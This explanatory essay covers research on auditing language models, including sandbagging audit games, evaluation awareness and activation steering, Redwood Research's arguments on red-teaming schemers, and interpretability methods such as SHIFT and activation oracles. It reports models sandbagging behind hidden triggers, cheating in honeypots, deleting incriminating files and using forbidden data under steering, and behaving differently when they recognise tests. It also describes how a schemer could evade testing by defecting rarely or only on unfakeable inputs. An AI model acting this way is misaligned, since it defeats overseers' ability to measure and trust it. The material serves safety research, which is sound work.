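Every model in AuditBench has something to find, and the agent gets ten guesses. A company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know when it is safe. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included safe models. Sandbagging means hiding a capability, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills.

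A red team of researchers prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they performed worse than they could, unless the input contained a hidden signal. The other three were safe, but the red team gave two of them harmless oddities, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditors, called the blue team, then had to estimate the chance that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was 90% or more for a sandbagging model or 50% or less for a safe one.

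The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running deception probes. It classified one model correctly. It estimated a more than 90% chance that each of the three safe models was sandbagging, and wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar was one of the two sandbagging models. The red team had trained it to imitate a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural.

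The probes had given Cedar high scores for deception across many tests, and no other model had scored high so consistently. But the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to change its verdict. The double negatives had set off false alarms in two models, one safe and one sandbagging, and the team had no reliable way to correct for them. It had also compared the probe scores with a small set of ordinary conversations, which made a different safe model look suspicious. That false alarm disappeared when the researchers used a larger and more varied set after the game.

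In the first phase, the probes provided information about Cedar but added almost nothing to the decision, because the team lacked evidence about the probes' error rates, especially on unusual but harmless models. A company would need to test even a better probe on a varied collection of safe models, including some with odd habits unrelated to deception.

In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models. It trained each model it tested repeatedly on one correct worked example from a test, then measured how much the model's score rose across the whole test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, so the team recognised it as a sandbagger. The team also cleared one of the safe models, but it lowered its estimate for the other sandbagging model and ended with two correct classifications out of five. It ran out of time to try the method on the one test where that model was sandbagging. Analysis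 after the game showed that the training would have raised the model's score there by about 35 percentage points.

The method still produced false alarms, because training also improved some of the safe models. One gained 10 percentage points on a difficult science test, and the team continued to suspect it. Even so, Taylor and colleagues found that training worked better for detection than anything else the team had tried.

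The blue team changed the model's weights through training and then looked at its behaviour without reading any internal computation, so this use of internals isn't interpretability in the sense used here. Access to internals can therefore strengthen an audit by allowing a better behavioural test. An outside auditor that can arrange this training through the developer may get much of the benefit without seeing the weights or activations.

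The rules of the game also affected the comparison, because the red team could train its models to defeat black-box methods but not to defeat white-box detectors directly. This made black-box methods look weaker than they would be against an opponent who ignored them. The rules do match the situation of a developer that keeps interpretability out of training, as Amodei recommends when he compares it to a hidden test set. The results show how an audit can go wrong, but five models in the main game and one blue team are too few to provide reliable error rates.

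### Measuring the gain over the best alternative

An auditor who already has scaffolded text completion needs to know whether an activation oracle would be worth adding. These studies often test something different, which is whether a tool is useful to someone with little else. Sheshadri and colleagues added each tool to an agent that could otherwise only chat, and Cywiński and colleagues mostly compared each technique with simply reading the exchange.

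Ranking tools by their separate results doesn't show how much access to internals adds to an audit, because it doesn't show how many flaws the tools both miss. If a black-box tool finds 58% of planted flaws and a white-box tool finds 40%, adding the white-box tool could raise the share found by anything from zero to 40 percentage points.

| Study | What the researchers added internals to | Effect on detection |
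|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | An agent with ordinary chat | Between a gain of 6.7 points and a loss of 3.8, depending on the group of models |
| Cywiński and colleagues | The text of an exchange | Better guesses in most settings, but prefilling did better on direct questions |
| EleutherAI | Its own strong black-box detector | Mean AUROC rose from 0.926 to 0.945 |

AuditBench would allow a direct test. Researchers could give the agent scaffolded text completion and add each of the five white-box tools in turn. They would keep the total amount of investigation the same, because a second tool takes effort that the agent could have spent on the first. With 56 models and 16 investigations of each, this would take 4,480 investigations, compared with 11,648 for the original comparison of 13 sets of tools. Researchers should also include some models with no planted behaviour, because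 a tool may find more real faults simply by raising more suspicions.

### What planted flaws leave open

When researchers plant a flaw, they know the right answer in advance, but planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Small, narrow rounds of training can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. Cywiński and colleagues found this after an earlier draft, for which they had trained two of their three kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations. This made white-box tools unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. They later used at least ten times as much unrelated material as material about the secret.

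The black-box tools may also have had an unfair advantage. Many of the AuditBench models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, so it is unsurprising that scaffolded text completion, which asks a model to continue a document, did so well on them. A real model that developed a hidden aim through rewards for its actions might never have read a description of that aim, and the same tool could be much less useful. The weaker results on models that had learned from conversations are probably a better guide to that case, but even those models learned from clear demonstrations of a behaviour that someone had chosen.

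Companies also put far more effort into training a commercial model to sound friendly, honest and helpful than researchers put into their test models, but they may not have tried to shape its internals. An auditor could therefore learn less from its answers than from a test model's, and relatively more from its activations. This would favour Amodei's side of the argument, although none of the experiments described here tests this possibility.

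The planted flaws were also mostly fixed behaviors. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform under certain conditions, so the models could do so without reasoning about the audit. A model that sandbagged to protect its own goal might reveal this in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt to the auditor's methods and become harder to catch.

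## Tests a model recognises, and internal readings nobody can confirm

A model that recognises an audit can change its behaviour during it. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, two versions of the same model, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Interpretability can help, but internal readings may also be wrong, and researchers need to check them against behaviour.

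### How recognition changes a score

People mostly worry that a model will look safer than it is when it recognises a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested this with a honeypot, a scenario that offers an easy chance to misbehave. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line to the prompt describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the honeypot was obvious.

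Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models handled warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

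Hsu and Arnesen think that what the models inferred the test was measuring mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. The models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because a warning then looked like a trick. This is a correlation, and a confusing scenario could cause both the wrong inference and the failure. The test cases also matched the real ones only approximately.

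A developer therefore can't correct a score by assuming that recognising a test always improves it. Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem either, because the model may recognise other tests without saying so. More realistic scenarios should help, but OpenAI warns that newer models may recognise a scenario as artificial even if older ones didn't. A model can even recognise a simulation based on real conversations if the invented tool results are inconsistent.

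### Finding and suppressing recognition

Researchers who can alter a model's activations can also look for a pattern linked to recognising tests, weaken it while the model runs, and see whether the model behaves differently.

Suppose the company wants to do this with its coding model. It writes two short texts that are alike except that one describes a test and the other an ordinary conversation. It records the model's activations h at the end of each text and subtracts one set from the other, which gives a direction:

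v = h(test) − h(conversation).

The company then reruns its scenarios. At every token (a word or part of a word), it replaces the activations h with h − cv, where c sets the strength of the change. If c is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. The company counts how often the model misbehaves and how often it still mentions a test, which indicates whether the suppression worked. It also repeats the experiment with random directions to check whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect.

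Sparse autoencoders also provide directions. Researchers can compare snapshots of a model from training, find the features that become more active on test scenarios as training goes on, and suppress them.

### The check on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes experiments with 14 directions. Four came from pairs of contrasting texts. The other ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The table gives the results for three sets of scenarios.

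| Scenarios | Responses that mentioned a test, before suppression | Misaligned actions before suppression | Misaligned actions after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests much less often, but only some of these suppressions led to misaligned actions, mostly in 1% to 5% of responses. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions.

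Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it had also improved in other ways. Even with recognition suppressed, it did no worse on the honeypots than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time. Suppression had a stronger effect on a copy of Sonnet 4.5 from earlier in training, which in some cases then misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots.

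The samples are small. If a model misbehaves on 8 of 100 prompts, its true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 15%. The highest of 14 results also tends to overstate the effect of the direction that produced it. The financial crimes result is hard to interpret because the model seldom mentioned a test there, so there may have been little recognition to suppress.

The experiments also produced some evidence that the model recognised tests without saying so. In one honeypot, a company's AI assistant has a chance to delete incriminating files while nobody is logging its actions. Sonnet 4.5 refused without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed an internal direction associated with testing, it carried out its routine tasks and deleted the files.

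The researchers found similar evidence with a different technique. They took the differences between the probabilities that Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 gave to each possible next word, then exaggerated those differences when generating text. With the differences exaggerated, the model mentioned tests more often, sometimes in scenarios where the ordinary model had not. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore carry some sign of recognising a test even when it is unlikely to say so.

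None of this requires the model to deceive anyone. Anthropic notes that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. That would still be a problem for the company, because the model might not get that reminder in real use.

### What else the steering may change

The random features rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that any large enough disturbance makes the model misbehave. But a few random directions can't show what every other direction would do. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models plan stories, used one random direction as a control, and it changed the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. The direction being studied had a much larger effect, so the comparison was still useful, but the researchers called a single random direction a limited control.

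Random directions also control for the size of the disturbance but not its meaning. *White-Box Interpretability*, by hugobowne, summarises experiments in which Anthropic steered Claude Mythos Preview with directions for emotions. Positive emotions led to more destructive actions and negative ones to fewer. Emotions have no obvious connection with testing, so a rise in bad behaviour after suppressing "recognition" could come from a change in something like caution. Better controls would include directions for caution, distrust and moral concern.

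The strength of the steering adds uncertainty. Anthropic adjusted it by hand to get the largest visible effect without seriously degrading the model, and used a classifier to exclude garbled responses, but subtler damage could remain. In the example with the deleted files, the steered model didn't reason about the deletion at all, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or weakened its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one model returned empty responses under some combinations of strength and layer, and that steering towards recognition made models mention tests more often, by an amount that varied between models.

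Recognising a test may also be part of how a model recognises misuse, since both require noticing that a request is not what it seems. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic making this point after suppression led that model to cooperate more with harmful instructions. If suppression removes suspicion in general, the rerun will exaggerate how badly the model behaves with real users, whose requests may look just as suspicious as the testers' requests.

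thezvi remarks that this should not be hard to test. One way would be to replay real attempts at misuse from the company's logs, including only those in which the model showed no sign of suspecting a test. If suppressing the direction makes the model comply with these as well, the direction probably carries a more general suspicion.

### The same check on later models

Anthropic repeated its suppression experiments for Claude Opus 4.5, and later for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a customer gives a model), but had little effect on other evaluations. It also made the model mention tests less often, but did little to reduce its unspoken recognition of them. A good result after suppression is less reassuring if the model still recognised the test.

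*Evaluation Awareness* (hugobowne) reports a similar result for Mythos Preview: suppressing the model's awareness of being evaluated made it cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with that awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic found a slightly larger effect on deception and important omissions than in earlier models, though it called the effect modest.

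By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour but thought the trend deserved close attention.

Anthropic's white-box scoring linked recognition of a test to a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of recognition's effect on the model's behaviour. The 43% could include choices that recognition made better, choices it made worse, and harmless ones such as pointing out that the scenario looks artificial. Without that estimate, the company can't use the scoring to correct the audit's results.

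Developers may be able to get part of the estimate without steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines a model that writes a marker more often when a prompt presents the scenario as an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, and prompts like this worked better than steering its activations. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a company can also evaluate a deployed model.

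Prompts can therefore substitute for steering if the model believes them. However, a model that looks for signs of a test might treat the statement "this is not an evaluation" as one. Steering doesn't depend on persuading the model, so it could be most useful when prompts are least reliable.

### Why good behaviour rarely clears a model

Suppression matters more if ordinary tests can't show that a model is safe. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues in *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* that they can't, at least for scheming, in which a model deliberately tries to defeat its developers' safety measures. In behavioural red-teaming, developers search hard for inputs that make the model do something very bad. Redwood treats this as a classification problem in which developers can err by releasing a schemer or by blocking a safe model.

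Redwood Research gives the example of a developer that wants a test to block 95% of schemers and only 10% of other models. Such a test would pass 90% of safe models and 5% of schemers, so a safe model would be 18 times as likely to pass as a schemer, which the post rounds to 20. This ratio is the Bayes factor. If the chance of scheming is 20% before testing, passing a test with a factor of 18 lowers it to 1.4%. A factor of 9, from a test that is right 90% of the time for both kinds of model, lowers it to 2.7%, and a factor of 2 lowers it only to 11%. Redwood thinks red-teaming might provide a factor of 2 but would struggle to reach 10.

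One reason is that a schemer could act only on inputs it thinks nobody could have faked. For example, it might wait for a million-token context that includes research papers written after its training and results from experiments it ran itself. A developer might be able to fake all this with a great deal of work, but a single mistake could reveal the fake.

A schemer could also avoid detection by misbehaving very rarely. This works even if it can't recognise tests, so suppressing recognition would not help expose it. Suppose customers will use the model a million times and the company tests it on 1,000 inputs. If the model misbehaves at random once in every 100,000 uses, the tests have about a 1% chance of catching it, but customers should expect about ten incidents.

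Searching harder for inputs that expose a scheming model leads to false alarms. Automated methods can find inputs that make almost any model behave badly, so a developer who finds one may have caught a scheming model or merely confused a safe one. Redwood Research argues that these results are ambiguous and that developers could interpret them in their own favour.

The best reply is that the factor of 20 is specific to one decision. In the release-or-hold example, the company needed to lower the chance that the model was unsafe from 20% to below 10%, which takes a factor of just over 2.25. Red-teaming alone could come close to that. The higher requirement better suits cases where an unsafe release would be far worse than in that example, which is the kind of case Redwood has in mind.

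Tests may also work better than the argument suggests because scheming is hard to do reliably. The model would have to work out its strategy again each time, or retain it, and then follow it without a slip. Redwood Research accepts that weak schemers might be careless, and that a model with few chances to cause a catastrophe can't let most of them pass. It also thinks red-teaming could produce strong evidence that a model is scheming, and supports making red-teaming part of a wider plan.

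Some people have argued from Sonnet 4.5's results that recognising tests can't be the main reason it behaves well. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment* includes the point that the model had no way to know it was in a test during parts of the evaluation, because it could easily face identical situations in real use. One reply is that a scheming model would usually misbehave only when very confident of success, so it would behave well in those situations too. Suppressing recognition doesn't resolve this disagreement, but it can show whether a model behaves well because it thinks it is in a test.

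### Checking an internal reading against behaviour

Internal readings can also mislead, because a feature's label is only a hypothesis. Anthropic has also trained a version of Mythos Preview to describe activations in words. According to hugobowne, these descriptions may be made up, although Anthropic treats a concept that appears consistently across many positions in the text as solid evidence. Checking for consistency helps catch random errors, but a model with a systematic bias would produce the same error at every position.

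Behaviour provides a more independent check on an internal reading. Researchers first write down what the model should do if the reading is right. They test this prediction on new responses without intervening, then change the relevant activations and see whether the model's action changes as predicted. They also change random features by the same amount to see how much any change of that size affects the action.

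Anthropic followed most of these steps in its work on the feature labelled "Fake or suspicious content". Its researchers saw that the feature became more active on honeypots during training, while Sonnet 4.5 became less likely to misbehave on them. If the feature was helping to restrain the model, suppressing it should increase misbehaviour.

They tested this in 50 automated audits. Suppressing the feature increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random features. In one audit, the model had to train a content moderation system and had access to real user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally left the data out, but with the feature suppressed it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Most of the increase in concerning behaviour came from the model going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios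 rather than pursuing harmful aims of its own.

The researchers also analysed ten unsteered responses to each of 100 honeypot prompts. An earlier copy of the model generated them, because the final version gave too few responses that didn't mention a test. Among the earlier copy's responses that didn't mention one, this feature and three related ones predicted misaligned actions better than chance, but explained only a small part of the variation between responses.

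The intervention is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour, and the natural responses are weaker evidence that it does so in ordinary use. Neither shows that the feature represents recognising a test, because a general sense that something is suspicious could produce the same results.

### Evidence that other people will accept

The company's researchers may be convinced that a probe has detected scheming, but they still have to persuade managers to delay a profitable release, or regulators to intervene. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* expects that the people in charge won't take strong and expensive measures if a probe shows deception but nobody can see anything wrong with the model's actions. It expects this even when the method has good theoretical and experimental support.

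Interpretability can still contribute. Researchers might use a reading to find an input on which the model does something plainly terrible, and then show people the behaviour. They could also use a reading to support one explanation of an action, for example that a model sabotaged a piece of research rather than making a mistake. Redwood Research says in a footnote that internal evidence could be enough if behaviour backs it up fairly directly, as when malign reasoning inside a model also predicts what it does.

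A strong reply is that people often accept technical evidence they can't follow. A jury can rely on a DNA match without understanding the chemistry, because laboratories have measured how often the method is wrong. Interpretability researchers could try to earn similar trust by testing probes on models with known flaws and publishing the error rates. That trust would still rest partly on behavioural evidence, since researchers have to establish that the test models were unsafe. It would also be weaker for models much more capable than the ones tested.

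One reader of the post took it as a challenge for interpretability researchers to explain their findings better. Some people may not need persuading, though. Redwood Research accepts that a company's own staff could take more precautions based on a probe's results, and that an agreement made in advance could require action when a detector raises an alarm. Behavioural evidence is therefore most needed when someone has to convince sceptics after the event.

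The two Redwood arguments are compatible. A safe model and a careful schemer can behave alike, so an explanation of a model's internals could add evidence that good behaviour doesn't provide. But such an explanation is unlikely to persuade many people until someone has used it to predict or change what the model does.

### When each method needs the other

In the release-or-hold example, suppose ordinary tests provide a Bayes factor of 2, so that a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 20% to 11%. The company still holds the model. It then suppresses the model's recognition of the tests and reruns them, and the model passes again. If this second pass is 1.5 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, the chance falls to 7.7% and the company can release it. Neither pass would have justified release alone. The methods are complements because the behavioural evidence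 is too weak to settle the decision by itself.

Suppose the company develops tests so realistic that a pass cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 20. A pass then lowers the chance to 1.2%, which is low enough to release the model. The company would reverse that decision only if misbehaviour in the rerun was about nine times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. Misbehaviour under steering is unlikely to be such strong evidence, because the steering may have caused it. More realistic tests therefore substitute for suppression in this decision. The ordinary tests also substitute for it if they catch the model planting a backdoor, because the company will then hold the model back whatever the rerun shows.

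The gain also disappears if nobody can confirm what the internal direction represents. A pass in the rerun might then mean only that the model still recognised the test despite the steering, and a failure might mean that the steering made the model less cautious. If safe and unsafe models are equally likely to pass, the rerun has a factor of 1, the chance stays at 11%, and the company holds the model as before.

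*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. If so, one model's grades of behaviour are a weaker check on feature labels that another model in the family wrote.

How good the tests must be to make the rerun unnecessary depends on the decision. A company that released models only when the chance of danger was below 1% would still hold the model back after the realistic tests, because the chance would be 1.2%. A pass in the rerun, with the same factor of 1.5, would lower it to 0.8% and allow the release.

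## Using interpretability to judge work people cannot check

Realistic tests and suppression help the company decide whether to release a finished model. If interpretability revealed how the model arrived at a code change, it could also help the company grade that change during training, even when nobody could tell whether the change was good.

### Two classifiers with the same answers

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, proposed this approach in April 2024 and called it cognition-based oversight. Overseers judge a model by whether it carries out the intended computation, not only by its output.

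Developers usually tell a good model from a bad one by finding inputs on which their outputs differ in important ways, then deciding which outputs are better. Scalable oversight methods such as debate help with that decision. Marks pessimistically assumed that people can't distinguish the models by their behavior, so they can only do so by examining the models' internals.

This assumption is hard to make precise for models that write code, so Marks used classifiers, which only sort inputs into categories. Let D be all the inputs that the classifiers will meet, and A the part of D for which people have reliable labels. The classifiers C₁ and C₂ agree on everything in A,

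C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in A,

but disagree on some of the rest of D. Researchers have to say which is more accurate on D. They can read the classifiers' activations, but they can't use any labelled example on which the classifiers disagree, because that would give away the answer. In the hard version of the problem they can't see unlabelled examples of this kind either.

Suppose the company trains two classifiers to mark code changes as safe or unsafe, and in its labelled data every unsafe change lacks comments while every safe change has them. One classifier learns to recognise backdoors and the other learns to recognise missing comments. Both are perfect on this data, so more tests on it can't distinguish them, and neither can better critics, because there are no wrong verdicts to find. Both methods add nothing here because the example assumes that unsafe code and missing comments always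 occur together. In practice the company could often write a well-commented backdoor and see which classifier missed it, and interpretability would then add much less.

### How SHIFT works

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried to solve a simple case with a technique called SHIFT. They trained a classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, to predict people's professions from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could label every training example correctly by predicting gender.

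The researchers then split the model's activations into features with sparse autoencoders and estimated how much the classifier relied on each one. The effect of a feature f on a biography x is

effect = m(x with f set to zero) − m(x),

where m is the classifier's loss, which is high when it gives the correct label a low probability. A large positive effect means that the classifier does worse without the feature. Calculating this separately for every feature would take too long, so the researchers used an approximation based on gradients. It produced a list of 67 features.

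A person then read passages in which each feature was most active, looked at the words the feature made more likely, and judged whether it was relevant to someone's profession. The person judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant, including some that promoted language associated with women. The researchers set those 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. As an optional step, they then retrained the classifier on the original data with the features still removed.

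| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
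| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

An accuracy of 50% on gender is no better than guessing, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender. Concept bottleneck probing is an older technique in which the classifier's only input is how closely a text matches a list of concepts. The methods in the two rows with balanced labels had an unfair advantage, because the researchers chose what to remove using labels that were unavailable to SHIFT. SHIFT still matched the better of the two on profession and outperformed it in the worst group.

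The person's judgement and the autoencoder were complements, because the person could only judge features they could interpret. When the researchers tried SHIFT with single neurons instead of the autoencoder's features, they abandoned the attempt because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Balanced labels could largely substitute for the person's judgement, since they led to the same overall accuracy. SHIFT is therefore most useful when nobody has such labels, which is also when people most need help with oversight.

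### Why confidence in SHIFT has fallen

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that removing gender bias from these probes is too simple a task to validate SHIFT, because words such as "she" reveal gender in a biography. The paper, which uses a different model, reports that a classifier trained on the biased data with gender-related words deleted reached 92.7% accuracy on unbiased data, so an autoencoder may be unnecessary for someone who knows which words to delete.

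One reply accepted that simple deletion could match SHIFT on this task and described the evidence that SHIFT would work more generally as very weak. It also pointed out that people must already know the misleading pattern to delete the right words, while SHIFT can expose a pattern nobody has noticed. In the company's case, SHIFT might reveal the classifier's reliance on missing comments before anyone thinks to check for it.

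Another reader questioned whether the experiment had followed the rules of the hard version. The researchers had interpreted the features using a large collection of general text, which probably included biographies on which a gender classifier and a profession classifier would disagree. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would have been enough to interpret the features, since some were active only on female pronouns. Strictly, those biographies couldn't rule out a feature for female pronouns that refer to nurses. Marks thought this far-fetched, but expected such doubts to be more serious for larger models and subtler behaviour.

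Later tests haven't settled whether people can judge subtler features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) improved SHIFT's results with autoencoders specialised for the subject, but it chose the features to remove by trying different numbers of them on balanced data, so it didn't test human judgement. A survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), notes that sparse autoencoders have since drawn criticism and produced negative results, and they helped little overall in AuditBench. In 2024 Marks argued that a company limited to interpretability, with a year left before releasing a superintelligent system, should spend that year improving SHIFT. That would be harder to defend now, at least for a version based on today's autoencoders.

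### What counts as oversight

One critic liked Marks's research plan but objected to calling it scalable oversight. The critic wrote that the term usually means working out how good a model's actions are in a particular case, and that whether the model would behave badly in some other case is a different problem. If scalable oversight included both, solving it would solve the whole safety problem, and the term would no longer distinguish between difficulties that need different solutions.

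Marks largely agreed and edited the proposal, but gave two ways interpretability could help people judge particular outputs. Researchers could use it to build a classifier for one kind of bad output, such as faked results, though training the model on the classifier's outputs might weaken the classifier. They could also use the model's internal signals to choose which outputs deserve closer attention and what to look for in them. If a model that guards a vault seems to pay unusual attention to one camera, people can check whether it has tampered with that camera.

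Under the critic's definition, critics and debaters help people grade an existing output, while interpretability is used to look for dispositions that no output has revealed. These separate jobs make the methods seem to work well together, but don't by themselves make them complements in the economic sense. Under the broader definition, interpretability is another way to do the same job as debate, so the two seem to compete for the same funding. Marks's second use of interpretability fits neither description, because the internal signal makes ordinary grading more productive.

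Suppose the coding model submits 1,000 changes a day, ten of them contain backdoors, and the engineers have time to examine 50 with a critic's help. If they choose at random, they will examine a backdoor about once every two days. If they use a probe to select the 50 and six of those contain backdoors, the benefit depends on how well the engineers can recognise a backdoor when they examine it.

| Chance of recognising a backdoor in an examined change | Found per day, random choice | Found per day, probe's choice | Gain from the probe |
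|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 3.0 | 2.75 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 5.4 | 4.95 |

Better critics make the probe more valuable, so the methods are complements. They become substitutes if the critics can examine every change, the company rejects anything that either the critics or the probe flags, and their misses are independent. The probe then stops three extra backdoors a day when the critics catch half of all backdoors, but only 0.6 when they catch 90%. The critic's definition is more useful because it requires people to specify which decision the probe is supposed to improve, and that decision determines whether the methods are complements or substitutes.

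### Knowledge that people don't share

The problem is hardest when a model knows more than its judges. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers. Marks treats this as another case of two classifiers that agree, here on every statement that people can judge reliably. One labels a statement true if the model's best guess is that it is true, and the other labels it true if clever people would believe it.

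Marks expected SHIFT to find the relevant features here, but doubted that people could tell which ones to remove. A feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to clever people" would be active on almost all the same passages. Researchers label features by looking at when they are active and which words they promote, so telling these two apart could be as hard as judging the original statements. Some features would still be suspicious, such as one for the questioner's intelligence, if the classifier used it to decide what the answer was and not just how to phrase it.

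Researchers at EleutherAI tested probes on this problem in 2023 using "quirky" models. They trained each model to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. Probes could usually recover the correct answer from the model's activations even when the model gave Bob's wrong one, but they did less well on questions harder than the ones they were trained on.

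This is encouraging evidence that a model's internals can contain an answer that is missing from its output. But these models had to give the correct answer whenever Alice appeared, so training favored keeping it in a readable form. A model trained only to give answers its judges will accept might not represent the truth as separately from those answers.

Marks was more hopeful about measurement tampering, where a model interferes with the evidence people use to check its work. A classifier that predicts what a vault's cameras will show has to represent the cameras, while one that predicts whether the vault is secure may not need to. People could recognise the difference without knowing what had happened in the vault. The coding company's equivalent would be a classifier that predicts whether the tests will pass instead of whether the program works. If the classifier depends heavily on features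 for the test files, an engineer can be suspicious of it without understanding the program.

Interpretability therefore helps most when the unwanted computation is easier to recognise than the faulty output. In the biographies example, nobody could tell the classifiers apart by their answers, but a feature for female pronouns was obvious. When the computation and the output are equally hard to recognise, the engineers gain little by inspecting one instead of the other.

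### Explanations written by models

A person could read all 67 features in the SHIFT experiment. But *SAGE* (2025) gives the example of an autoencoder with 16,000 features, and *SAEExplainer* (2026) used one about eight times as large. At two minutes a feature, reading all the features in the larger one would take more than 4,000 hours. Models therefore write most feature descriptions. *SAEExplainer* reports that Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, uses GPT-4o-mini by default and also offers descriptions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

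Other models describe activations directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a copy of a language model to answer questions about activations from the original. They add the original's activation v to the copy's own activation h at a placeholder in the question, after scaling it to the same size:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The researchers trained the copy on about a million examples. Some contained questions about hidden instructions, some contained yes-or-no questions about a text, and in others the copy had to give the words just before or after the point where the researchers had taken the activation. The company could then ask such an oracle, in plain English, whether its coding model was hiding something.

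People also struggle to check explanations of this kind, so the explanations need oversight before they can be used for oversight. An engineer who can't follow a thousand-line change probably can't verify a paragraph about the billions of numbers that produced the change either.

### How researchers score the explanations

Feature descriptions are the easiest to test because they predict when a feature will be active. A feature labelled "file deletion" should be active on commands that delete files and inactive on similar commands that don't. *SAGE* uses an agent that proposes several explanations, tests them on the autoencoder and revises them. These tests check whether a description fits the feature's activity on the chosen inputs, but not what the feature does inside the network.

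Comparing a new description with an existing one takes less work. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses filtered descriptions from Neuronpedia as references, and acknowledges that the score measures agreement with them rather than correctness. If a reference wrongly labels "avoiding notice" as "politeness", a model that repeats the mistake gets a better score than one that corrects it.

Researchers can test activation oracles on models with known secrets. On the secret-word task from Cywiński and colleagues, the oracle answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On the coded instructions it scored 59%, compared with 52%. Karvonen and colleagues also taught models facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. With open models, it correctly named details such as the person's favourite food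 about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without training. These scores are low, but the answers weren't in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to score explanations without knowing the answer. One model turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The score is

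1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (variance of the activations).

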